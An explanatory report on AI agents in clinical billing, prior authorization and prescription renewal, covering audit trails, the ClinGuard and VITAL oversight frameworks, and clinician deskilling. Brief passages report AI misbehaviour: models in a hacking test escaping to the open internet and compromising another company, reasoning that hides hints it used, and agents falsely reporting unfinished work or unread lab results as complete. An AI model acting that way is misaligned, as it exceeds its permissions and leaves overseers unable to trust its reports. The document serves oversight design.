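It is also unclear how much AI raises billed severity, meaning how sick the codes make patients look. A rise could be legitimate if software finds real conditions that busy staff used to leave out, but it could also come from codes for illnesses that nobody diagnosed or treated. Private insurers had an incentive to code more illness before AI, because Medicare pays them more for sicker members. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated in 2025 that more intensive coding raised those payments by about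 10%, or $40 billion a year.

Telling auditors to look for only some kinds of error can raise an organisation's bills even as its coding becomes more accurate. Suppose software codes 1,000 charts and bills 40 of them too high and 40 too low. If the hospital tells its coders to look for missed revenue, they might correct 30 of the low bills but only five of the high ones. Errors fall from 80 to 45, but 35 of those left are overcharges and only ten are undercharges. An insurer or federal investigator would see a pattern of overbilling that an accuracy report wouldn't show. Under the False Claims Act, a hospital can be liable for triple damages if it bills the government falsely with reckless disregard for the truth, so it needs to count overcharges and undercharges separately.

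### Faster approvals and fairer denials

Delay is a strong reason to automate. Undark (2026) reports that since January, most public health plans have had to meet federal deadlines of 72 hours for urgent requests and seven days for standard ones. Software can beat both deadlines when a request clearly meets the criteria, as in the Surescripts pilot, where approvals took 18 seconds. It can also spot a missing signature before the clinic submits a claim, so a clerk doesn't discover it through a denial weeks later.

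When software wrongly approves a request, the error usually costs the insurer money, though it can also expose a patient to a useless procedure. The insurer can look for such errors later by checking a sample. A wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. WISeR's rule that software can approve requests but only a clinician can deny them is therefore sensible, even though its payment scheme encourages denials.

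Whether automatic approval leads to better denials depends on what the insurer does with the time saved. For example, if nurses spend ten minutes on each of 10,000 monthly requests and software approves 7,000 of them, the same nurses can spend about 33 minutes on each of the other 3,000. If the insurer instead cuts its nursing staff by 70%, each remaining request still gets ten minutes, even though these are the hardest cases.

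Insurers and regulators could also measure wrongful denials without relying on appeals. Each quarter, an insurer could send a random sample of a few hundred unappealed denials to outside clinicians, who would read the full record without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The insurer would pay for any care they found necessary. If insurers also published the error rates, patients and employers could compare how often each insurer's unappealed denials were wrong.

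## Audit trails: recording what goes in and what comes out

Cigna had recorded who signed each denial and how fast, so reporters could calculate that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each one. Records like these cover the end of a process. To find out why an AI agent made a particular mistake, an investigator also needs records of the beginning, including the data the agent read and the instructions it followed.

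An audit trail is a time-stamped record of events that investigators can use to reconstruct an action and that nobody can change unnoticed. For AI systems, it helps to divide the trail into two records. The inward record shows what entered the system and how the system acted. The outward record shows what left the system, who received it, who approved it and what happened next. Neither term comes from a law or a technical standard, and the same software may well store both records.

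### The kidney test that nobody retrieved

Suppose a clinic runs a renewal agent inside its own record system, where laboratory results are available. The metformin patient asks for a renewal. Her blood test from three months ago put her estimated filtration rate, a measure of kidney function, at 27. American labelling rules out metformin below 30 because of the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The agent drafts the renewal, a physician approves it, and five weeks later the patient is in hospital. The two records might contain these entries:

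| Record | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Inward | Request | Metformin renewal, from the patient, 09:14 |
| Inward | Agent's identity | Renewal agent, under its own account |
| Inward | Model version | The exact model and software build in use that day |
| Inward | Instructions | Renewal protocol, version 6, with a list of sources to read |
| Inward | Data read | Medication list, pharmacy dispensing record, patient's answers |
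| Inward | Tools used | Record search, interaction checker, order form; no errors |
| Outward | Output | Draft order for 90 days of metformin, with a summary |
| Outward | Approver | A named physician |
| Outward | Time spent | 4 seconds, chart not opened |
| Outward | Edits | None |
| Outward | Override | None |
| Outward | Recipient | The patient's pharmacy, 09:31 |
| Outward | Result | Dispensed the next day; hospital admission five weeks later |

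If the clinic had only the outward record, the obvious explanation would seem to be that a physician approved a dangerous prescription in four seconds. The clinic would probably warn her and leave the agent running.

The record of the agent's inputs points to an earlier failure. The agent read three sources, none of which contained blood tests. It never queried the laboratory system, which was missing from the list of sources in its instructions. The summary on the physician's screen therefore had no kidney result, and studying it for a minute would not have revealed the problem. She could still have opened the chart, so her review failed too. But retraining her would do little while the agent skips the same test for every patient.

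The fix is a fixed rule enforced by ordinary software outside the language model. Before the agent can draft a metformin renewal, the software must fetch the patient's latest kidney result. If the result is missing, more than a year old or too low, the software sends the case to a physician. Otherwise it shows the result on the approval screen. The clinic should also search its inward records for earlier metformin renewals made without a laboratory query and recheck those patients. Without the inward records, it would have to open the chart of every patient whose metformin the agent had renewed.

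Different entries would have called for different repairs:

| What the records show | Repair |
|---|---|
| No laboratory query | Make the query compulsory |
| A query that failed | Treat a failed query as a reason to stop |
| A query that searched only the clinic's own laboratory | Connect the outside laboratories |
| The result of 27, read by the agent but ignored | Add a fixed limit that the model cannot override |
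| The result of 27, displayed on the approval screen | Cut the reviewer's workload and test how many errors she catches |

The log therefore has to include failed and empty searches, and what the reviewer's screen displayed. A reviewer at the end of a process may reject an implausible recommendation but still be unable to detect an earlier omission that her screen doesn't show (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *VITAL*, presents a framework for validating AI agents in drug development and was written mostly by researchers at AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA. The framework's minimum log for each run covers most of the fields above and adds the agent's intermediate plans, its retries and any safeguards triggered.

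Even a log like that may not show who was in charge. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that many failures come from unclear roles and weak oversight, which lists of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't capture. It proposes recording each transfer of authority, who was responsible for the final decision, and whether the AI's declared role matched its observed one. In the metformin case, the clinic's policy would describe the agent as an assistant, but if the log showed hundreds of four-second approvals without an edit, the agent would in effect be making the decisions. The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and a court case about an airline's chatbot, so nobody has yet shown that the extra fields help in a hospital.

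### HIPAA's audit standard

The security rules under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, bind hospitals, insurers and the vendors that handle patient data for them. The audit standard, a single sentence in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, requires these organisations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic health information. The section doesn't specify which fields to record or how long to keep them.

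A clinic could argue that it complied even if its log showed only that the agent opened the patient's record at 09:14, and not whether it read the kidney test. The word "examine" sets a stricter requirement, because storing the log isn't enough to meet it.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the federal health department has moved its target date for finalizing more specific security rules from May 2026 to July 2027. The law firm expects the department to adopt only some of its proposals, probably the less controversial ones.

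### Logging under the AI Act

Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with logs, and they have the same delayed start dates as the oversight duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the product after sale and monitor its operation.

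Article 12 sets minimum log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition at a distance. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. No such list would apply to a renewal agent, even if it counted as high-risk. The article does not require the agent's developer to log which sources the agent failed to read or how long the physician looked at the draft. The guidelines the European Commission must issue also cover Article 12, so they may add detail.

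The other two articles concern storage. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that developers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for hospitals and other users. Developers and users are each responsible only for the logs they control. If a vendor runs the agent on its own servers, the hospital may control very little of the record of what goes into the agent, so it should secure access to that record in the contract.

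Six months is also a short time to keep records in medicine. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive generally gives injured people three years to sue after they learn of the damage, its cause and who is liable. A developer that deleted all its records after six months might be unable to explain the system's decision. However, a court could find that the suitable period for a prescribing system was longer.

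### Rules for drug trials and manufacturing

Drug companies have worked with detailed audit-trail rules for decades. The American rule, 21 CFR Part 11, covers electronic records that companies must keep under FDA rules, including many records of clinical trials and manufacturing. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of operator entries and actions that create, change or delete records. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

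These rules would capture much of what a good audit trail needs to record about an agent's output, but less about what the agent reads, because reading a record doesn't create, change or delete anything. An agent could write its conclusion without reading a laboratory result and still leave an audit trail with every detail Part 11 requires. The word "operator" also suits a person at a keyboard better than an agent that plans its own steps.

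The EU's Annex 11, which covers computer systems in drug manufacturing, has a similar gap. It tells companies to consider, based on risk, having the system record all relevant changes and deletions, with the reason for each, and expects them to review these audit trails regularly. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* page describes a 2025 consultation on a revision of this annex and a new Annex 22 on AI.

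The draft of Annex 22 said that companies should not use large language models in critical manufacturing applications, so it largely did not address what agents should log. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the European Medicines Agency is reassessing that position and planned an expert workshop on it for 30 June and 1 July 2026. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations Ongoing Changes and What Lies Ahead* reports that many respondents to the consultation wanted rules based on risk and intended use rather than a ban on particular technologies. The annex was still a draft in August, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor. Another vendor, Scilife, says regulators aimed to send the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. If that text permits language models in critical work, it will need to specify what they must log.

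Burugupalli and colleagues compared Part 11, the AI Act, the draft Annex 22 and several other standards. They found that many mention audit trails or event logs, but few define how to reconstruct an agent's steps between the request and the output. A hospital that wants to be able to explain a metformin renewal will have to ask for more than the law requires.

### How chained hashes reveal changes

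After a patient is harmed, the clinic, the vendor and the physician could each benefit from altering the log. Someone might change a four-second approval to 90 seconds, or add a laboratory query that never happened. A common protection uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character produces a completely different string, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find another text that produces the same string.

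The software links the log entries together as follows:

1. It writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It writes the second entry, adds the first entry's hash to it, and calculates a hash of the two together.
3. It repeats this for every later entry, so that each hash depends on everything before it.

Each entry's hash is hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁), where H is the hash function, eₙ is the new entry and hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. If someone changes the approval time in entry 7, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 8. They can update that copy, but then entry 8 has a new hash that doesn't match the copy in entry 9, and so on to the end of the log.

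An administrator who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it, though. ClinGuard, a proposed control system for clinical AI agents (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), took 656 milliseconds to check a chain of 100,000 entries, and recalculating the hashes would probably not take much longer. An administrator could also delete the most recent entries, and the shorter chain would still pass every check. ClinGuard therefore adds a digital signature to each entry and regularly publishes the newest hash to an outside witness. It also requires storage that nobody can overwrite and a read-only copy for the people who oversee the system.

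For example, the clinic could send its newest hash to its insurer every midnight. If an administrator rewrote Tuesday's entries on Friday, the new chain would not match the hash the insurer received on Tuesday night. A change made before midnight on Tuesday could still go undetected.

Hashes also can't show that an entry is true or that the log is complete. If the software never records laboratory queries, the chain will be intact but useless for the metformin investigation.

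The agent must also be unable to change the log. Burugupalli and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking ability, exploited an unknown flaw, reached the open internet and compromised another company's systems. A renewal agent is unlikely to attack its clinic's log, but the clinic has no reason to give the agent an account that could change it.

The law covers little of this. Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't mention tampering, although Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* sensibly includes it among the questions companies should ask about their logs. HIPAA requires protection against improper changes to health information, so it covers a log only to the extent that the log contains such information.

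### Agents under a staff member's login

A clinic can quickly connect an AI agent to its record system by letting the agent use a physician's login. The log then lists everything the agent does under the physician's name. If the agent opens 400 charts while she is seeing patients, the log shows that she opened them.

In the metformin investigation, the log can include the entry "chart not opened" only because the agent has its own account. If the agent shared the physician's login, the log would show that her account had opened the patient's record at 09:14, and an investigator could mistake the agent's reading for her review. The hospital's privacy staff would also have trouble finding employees who open charts without a good reason, because the agent's activity would hide theirs.

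A shared login also gives the agent every permission the physician has. She may be able to prescribe opioids, while the agent only needs to draft renewals for a short list of drugs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes between controlling access and controlling action. Access control checks whether the agent may open the medication list, while action control also checks whether it may send a particular order when it tries to send it.

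HIPAA's rules come close to requiring separate accounts. They limit access to "persons or software programs" that have been granted rights, and require a unique name or number for tracking each user. But they don't specify whether an agent that works for a physician is a separate user. Part 11 is stricter about signatures. Each one must belong to one individual, and nobody else may reuse it.

An agent should have its own account with only the permissions it needs, and each log entry should name both the agent and the person or process it was working for. If several agents share a task, the log needs an entry for each handover. Otherwise, an investigator may know that a kidney result disappeared between the agent that searched the chart and the one that wrote the summary, but not at which step.

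Wu and colleagues report that record-system vendors broadly support reading data through a standard connection but tightly restrict outside software that writes orders or sends referrals. A clinic may have to negotiate a narrow permission for such software, and should do so before accepting a shared login as a temporary solution.

### ClinGuard

ClinGuard, developed mainly at Duke University, separates the agent that proposes an action from the software that permits it. The agent cannot carry out anything itself. Its proposal passes through five checks:

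1. Is the agent allowed to see these data and propose this action?
2. Does every claim point to a source?
3. Are the required steps complete, and does any policy forbid the action?
4. Is the proposal complete and consistent?
5. How risky is it, and which person must sign?

The software then approves the proposal, returns it for revision, or blocks it and passes it to a person. These decisions follow fixed, numbered versions of the institution's rules. For each decision, the log records a fingerprint of the data the agent received, the proposal, the outcome, the rule versions and the exact build of the checking software.

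In one worked example, the record of a patient's discharge to a nursing facility lists the data the agent requested, including the latest creatinine, a blood test of kidney function. If the metformin renewal had a record like this, an auditor could see almost at once that the creatinine line was missing.

ClinGuard has been tested only on a workstation, with synthetic patients and existing hospital records. The researchers took 300 proposals and introduced five faults into each: a missing requirement, an invented policy number, a skipped checkpoint, outdated patient data, and unfinished work reported as complete. They counted a fault as caught only if the expected check responded to the faulty version and not to the original.

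| Test data | Faulty proposals | Caught (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients | 1,000 | 91.1% (89.2–92.7%) |
| Hospital records | 500 | 87.4% (84.2–90.0%) |

With the synthetic patients, ClinGuard caught 99–100% of four kinds of fault but only 56.5% of missing requirements, the kind closest to the metformin error. The lower figure is partly an artefact, because every original proposal already lacked a required document and the check often responded to both the original and the altered version. In 95% of these cases, removing a further requirement turned a request for revision into a block.

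These results show only whether the checks work as designed, because Wu and colleagues derived the faults from the checks. An error that nobody had thought to write a rule for would be a harder test. ClinGuard could have stopped the metformin renewal only if someone had already specified that metformin requires a recent kidney test.

No proposal in the test reached approval, largely because the patient records lacked required documents. Because blocking every proposal also blocks every error, the test doesn't show whether ClinGuard can separate errors from sound proposals, or how it would perform on a normal day, when most proposals are sound. The checks added about a tenth of a second to model calls that took around 25 seconds, so speed is not a good reason to leave them out.

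ClinGuard also blocks any action it can't record in the log. This guarantees that no renewal goes through unrecorded, but a fault in the log would stop all renewals until staff took over. The researchers plan a randomised trial at Duke in which hospital units adopt the system at different times. Three of the five researchers have a patent application on the methods, which is another reason to wait for the trial's results.

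### VITAL

VITAL addresses an earlier decision: how much evidence an organisation should have before it uses an agent. It starts with a score:

R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient impact)

A is the agent's autonomy, rated from 1 for looking up information to 10 for changing its own behaviour over time. The multipliers for reversibility and transparency range from 1 to 1.5, and the multiplier for patient impact goes up to 3 for direct patient care.

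VITAL was written for drug development, but its formula can be tried on an agent that renews prescriptions. An agent that sends prescriptions within approved limits has an autonomy score of 7. If its actions are partly reversible and partly explainable, the multipliers for reversibility and explainability are both 1.25. The score is 7 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 3, or about 33, which falls in the "very high" band. A separate rule raises any agent with this much autonomy in direct patient care to "critical", the top category.

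VITAL rates risk before it counts human review as a safeguard, so adding a physician's approval does not lower the starting score. The score also depends on what the agent could do with its login and tools if other controls failed. A drafting agent that shares a physician's login could score as high as one that prescribes, even if clinic policy requires the physician's approval. This sensibly stops an organisation from calling a system low-risk merely because it has named a supervisor.

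Little evidence supports these numbers. Burugupalli and colleagues call the multipliers illustrative, and when they used a narrower range, three of their four example systems dropped to a lower risk category. Two of the four examples were real AstraZeneca systems. The examples showed how to apply VITAL, but they didn't test whether it detects dangerous agents or whether independent assessors would reach the same score. A planned 12–18 month evaluation would measure both.

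A clinic could adopt VITAL's list of log fields now, since the list doesn't depend on the formula. ClinGuard's records are also a useful model. But neither project has yet shown that better records mean fewer patients are harmed.

### Measuring review from the log

The outward record can show whether supervisors have a realistic chance to check the agent's work. Adults read about four words a second, so the physician who approved the metformin in four seconds could have read about 16 words. If the agent's summary had 150 words, she didn't read most of it. Very short times are therefore good evidence of poor review. A long time is only weak evidence of careful review, because the physician may have been on the phone with the summary open.

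Other measures have similar limits. A physician who knows a patient well may be right to approve a renewal without opening the chart. Edit counts can mislead, as the simulated inbox showed. A fall in reading time over a session is more informative, since it compares the physician with her own earlier pace. If she spends 80 seconds on each renewal at nine o'clock and 15 seconds at noon, the clinic should probably shorten the session.

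A long run without an override also deserves attention. At the rates in the earlier example of 400 renewals a day, the reviewer should stop about six errors in 500 renewals, and the chance that she stops none is about 0.2%. If the log shows no overrides in 500 cases, either the agent makes far fewer errors than the clinic assumed or the reviewer catches far fewer. The clinic can't tell which from the log alone, but it can find out by planting errors among her cases and seeing how many she catches.

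ClinGuard has an alarm for this pattern in its own checking software. It calls for a review if approvals reach 100% without a recent change in the rules, or if the mix of verdicts moves away from its usual level. It measures that mix with entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of each verdict. With logarithms to base 2, a mix of 91% approvals and 9% revisions gives an entropy of about 0.44, and approving everything gives an entropy of zero. Wu and colleagues warn that a low value can be normal when an agent is working well, so the alarm compares each unit with its own past. A clinic could apply the same measure to its human reviewers, with the same caution.

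### Stated reasons, private data and unread logs

Many AI models write out reasoning as they work, but this text may leave out things that influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. Newer models may be more reliable, but an investigator should give more weight to events that the surrounding software recorded. For example, if the agent wrote "recent laboratory results reviewed" and the log contains no laboratory query, the sentence is false.

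Copying everything the agent reads into the log also creates a privacy problem, because the log becomes a second medical record that thieves can steal and curious employees can browse. ClinGuard's example instead stores pointers to the data together with a hash, which keeps most of the private details out of the log. But if a chart changes after the agent reads it, the hash would show only that the data had changed, not what the agent originally saw.

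For a critical process, the clinic may need to keep an encrypted copy of the data that only a few investigators can open. If it stores that copy outside the chain, it can delete the data when the law requires and leave the hashes intact. A hash alone doesn't hide a simple value, because anyone can hash every plausible kidney test result and look for a match. The clinic should therefore hash a larger block of data that includes a random number.

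A clinic could use a log of every approval, edit and pause to find out whether its reviewers have too little time, but a manager could also use it to rank them by speed. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace, but it doesn't prohibit speed rankings. A clinic that wants accurate data should decide in advance how it will use the log, because reviewers who expect to be punished for short reading times can leave the screen open longer.

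These records are useful only if they are checked. With 13 fields for each of 400 renewals, the clinic would collect 5,200 entries a day, far too many for a person to read, so software has to search them. A search each evening for metformin renewals without a laboratory query would have found this patient before the pharmacy dispensed her tablets.

The clinic would first have to think of that search, and its older access logs could help. If physicians who renewed metformin by hand usually opened the laboratory results and the agent never does, someone should find out why. That person needs the authority to stop the agent while they investigate.

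## Keeping and teaching the skills that supervision needs

A physician who searches the log for metformin renewals that were made without a laboratory query has to know that the kidneys clear the drug from the body. She probably learned that by prescribing it. If agents take over routine prescribing, hospitals will need other ways to keep such knowledge fresh in experienced staff and to teach it to new staff.

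### What a supervisor has to be able to do

Supervision draws on three abilities:

- doing the task unaided, such as deciding whether a patient should stay on metformin
- judging the AI's output, such as noticing that a summary leaves out the kidney test
- running the system, which means knowing what it can't read, when to stop it and how to report a fault.

Staff need to be able to do a task themselves to judge an AI system's output, because people notice an omission only if they know what should be there. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026), a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, gives an example from heart ultrasound. Software can now guide someone with little training to a usable image, but that person may not recognise a poor view, a false shadow or an important abnormality, so the software's help can hide a bad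 scan.

Being good at the task isn't enough, though, since the trained physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice. A supervisor who knows the task has a chance of noticing an error, but only if she checks the AI's output.

Staff who run the system also need to know how it works. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* recommends that doctors learn how developers design and validate their tools, and that they report errors such as missed growths. An excellent prescriber may not know that the agent never reads laboratory results, and a technician may know this without understanding why it matters.

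### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken unaided skill comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Endoscopists look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer cancers later.

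*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. Because the centres were part of a randomised trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre while staff got used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

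| Period | Examinations | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about one patient in every 17 examined. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed almost the same at about six per 100 examinations, but these are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a change.

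Critics doubt that AI caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also questioned whether three months could erode a skill built over decades, and suggested that the doctors might only have changed their habits.

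In their list of limitations, Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, after which the centres used the free capacity for patients on waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether doctors were hurrying. The two centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls, with one dropping 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, since an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

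The results with the software on give another reason for caution. In an earlier trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth. If the Polish doctors had kept their skill and merely relaxed on days without AI, their rate with it should have been about 34%. It was 25.3%, close to the result of applying the device's benefit to a rate of 22.4%. Whatever lowered detection seems to have affected days with and without AI, which fits a heavier workload or different patients at least as well as dependence on software. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already weakened the skills of doctors in the comparison groups.

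### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which correlates with adenoma detection but doesn't need a laboratory result.

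| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced group showed no significant change at any point. The less experienced group found more polyps with AI. Its unadjusted rate afterwards was still higher than before, but almost all of that gain disappeared after adjustment for differences between the patients. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that AI caused neither learning nor deskilling.

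The Norwegian and Polish results conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so it doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian study also tested doctors after the AI had been taken away for good, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might fade once the AI is gone.

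A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half of one hospital's endoscopy rooms for three years, so examinations with and without it took place over the same period, as in Poland. Across 4,712 matched examinations, unaided detection didn't decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and those who had started with low rates stayed about the same.

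An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong for a non-randomised study at one hospital, with developers of the AI on the research team. Over three years, ordinary practice could also have improved doctors' skills enough to hide a loss from using the AI. The editorial contrasts the result with a decline in a Polish study, "especially among less experienced endoscopists", but that study included no inexperienced endoscopists.

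Detection rates can also fall for reasons unrelated to skill. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* reports that doctors using AI at a Montreal hospital found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three examinations of the day but in 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate was about 40% all day. The likely cause is fatigue from the software's alerts. Fewer alerts or shorter sessions would help, but more training would do little.

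*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review, calls the deskilling studies inconsistent, which is fair. A hospital shouldn't assume that AI will or won't weaken its doctors' skills within three months, but it can measure their detection with and without AI, as these researchers did.

### Lost, wrongly learned or never learned

Only someone who once had a skill can be deskilled. A trainee can also learn the skill wrongly from the AI, or never learn it. All three problems look the same from outside, because the supervisor approves a bad renewal, but they need different remedies.

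| Failure | How it happens with renewals | How to detect it | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the skill | A physician stops checking kidney results because the agent does the checking | Compare her unaided work with her own earlier work | Regular practice |
| Learning it wrongly | A trainee copies an agent that never looks at kidney results | Test her against an outside standard, never against the agent | Correction by an expert |
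| Never acquiring it | A trainee approves drafts and has never decided on a renewal herself | Test her with the AI switched off | Teaching from the start |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. The other evidence is less direct. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes an older study of accountants that is more relevant to long-term use. The accountants had relied on non-AI automated software for more than ten years. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

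Fewer studies have examined wrong learning. In a letter on the Polish results, gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists using AI moved their eyes less across the bowel wall and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. They worry that doctors end up looking for the software's marks instead of polyps. A trainee who learned to search that way would miss whatever the software missed and might never find out that there is a better method.

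A *JAMA* article that Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in October calls the third failure "never-skilling", and *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) calls it "upskilling inhibition". The best evidence comes from programming. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task, and half of them had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, Lenharo reports, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant group did especially badly on questions that asked them to find errors in code, which is close to what a supervisor does. But this was one task and one quiz, so it can't show how much either group would know after a year.

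### Training clinicians when AI does the easy cases

AI can improve a trainee's results without teaching the trainee much. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis from October 2026, covers performance with the software on. In the Norwegian study, the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI but kept almost none of the gain once it was off. Trainers who looked only at the assisted results would have thought these doctors were learning.

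Even those doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. None of the three colonoscopy studies followed complete beginners, who are most at risk. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* describes how trainees normally progress through steadily harder cases under supervision. An agent that takes the easy cases removes the early part of that training. If a clinic worked like Utah's pilot, a trainee would see only the 28% of requests that the software escalated, and would have to recognise unusual cases without having handled many routine ones.

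*Training future endoscopists*, based on a survey of American trainees, makes the sensible proposal that trainees start without AI, practise with it in simulation, and use it on patients more often as their basic skills develop. Programmes would set a standard for unaided detection that trainees must meet first. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies, which gives a rough idea of how long the unaided stage might last. That stage might be much shorter for renewals.

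Practising without AI can also harm patients, because beginners may miss growths that the software would have shown them. A programme could reduce that harm by having the trainee search first with the software hidden, and then letting her supervisor turn it on before the examination ends. She would also see at once what she had missed.

### Junior coders and clerks

Junior coders have traditionally learned on simple charts, which software now sends straight to billing. Their first work may instead be auditing the software's coding of charts that a senior coder would find difficult. They will struggle to notice a missing code if they have never built a full list of codes themselves.

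Clerks who prepare prior authorization requests face a similar problem. A clerk learns which scan an insurer wants partly by leaving it out and reading the denial. If an agent assembles the documents and she only presses "submit", she may not know enough about what a good request contains to notice when the agent starts leaving something out. The accountants' lapse suggests that experienced clerks could lose this knowledge too, although that lapse happened over more than a decade.

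Training is easier to arrange for coding and claims work than for endoscopy, because staff can reuse old charts and claims without risk to anyone. Suppose a hospital gives each new coder 20 closed charts a week, with the software's codes hidden. She codes them, then compares her answers with the software's and a senior coder's. After six months she has coded about 500 charts. The senior coder's answers need a second check, or the trainee could learn old mistakes. Closed claims also include the outcome, so a clerk can try to predict which requests the insurer refused and why.

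The obstacle is money, because a junior who recodes finished charts for practice earns the hospital nothing that week, and another hospital may hire her once she is good. Administrative departments that cut this training will save money at first but run short of competent auditors later.

### How good are the remedies?

Yuichi Mori, a researcher on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now." Several remedies are plausible, and some are better supported than others.

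The most common suggestion is regular work without AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter on the Polish study, recommend scheduled "AI-off practice" in real work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without AI. But the doctors in the Polish study still did 47% of the examinations in the analysis without AI after it was introduced. If exposure to AI lowered their skill, working without it almost half the time didn't prevent that. In Japan, performance stayed stable with a similar mix, so it isn't clear how much unaided work is enough, or whether the amount matters.

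There is a much better case for using AI-off work as a measurement. In the clinic with 400 renewals a day, a physician could handle a random 5% without the agent. At two minutes each, those 20 renewals would take 40 minutes. The clinic would learn how often its physicians make mistakes without the agent, which it needs to know to judge whether the agent is an improvement. The clinic has to choose the renewals at random, or the physician will get only the difficult ones.

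Indirect evidence supports having staff form their own judgment before they see the AI's. Doing so should reduce anchoring, and the programmers' quiz results suggest that people learn less when an assistant does the thinking. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues say that such "cognitive-forcing" techniques might help restore critical thinking, and they call for trials. An experienced reviewer has time to judge only a few cases this way, but a trainee is there to learn and could reasonably do it for every case.

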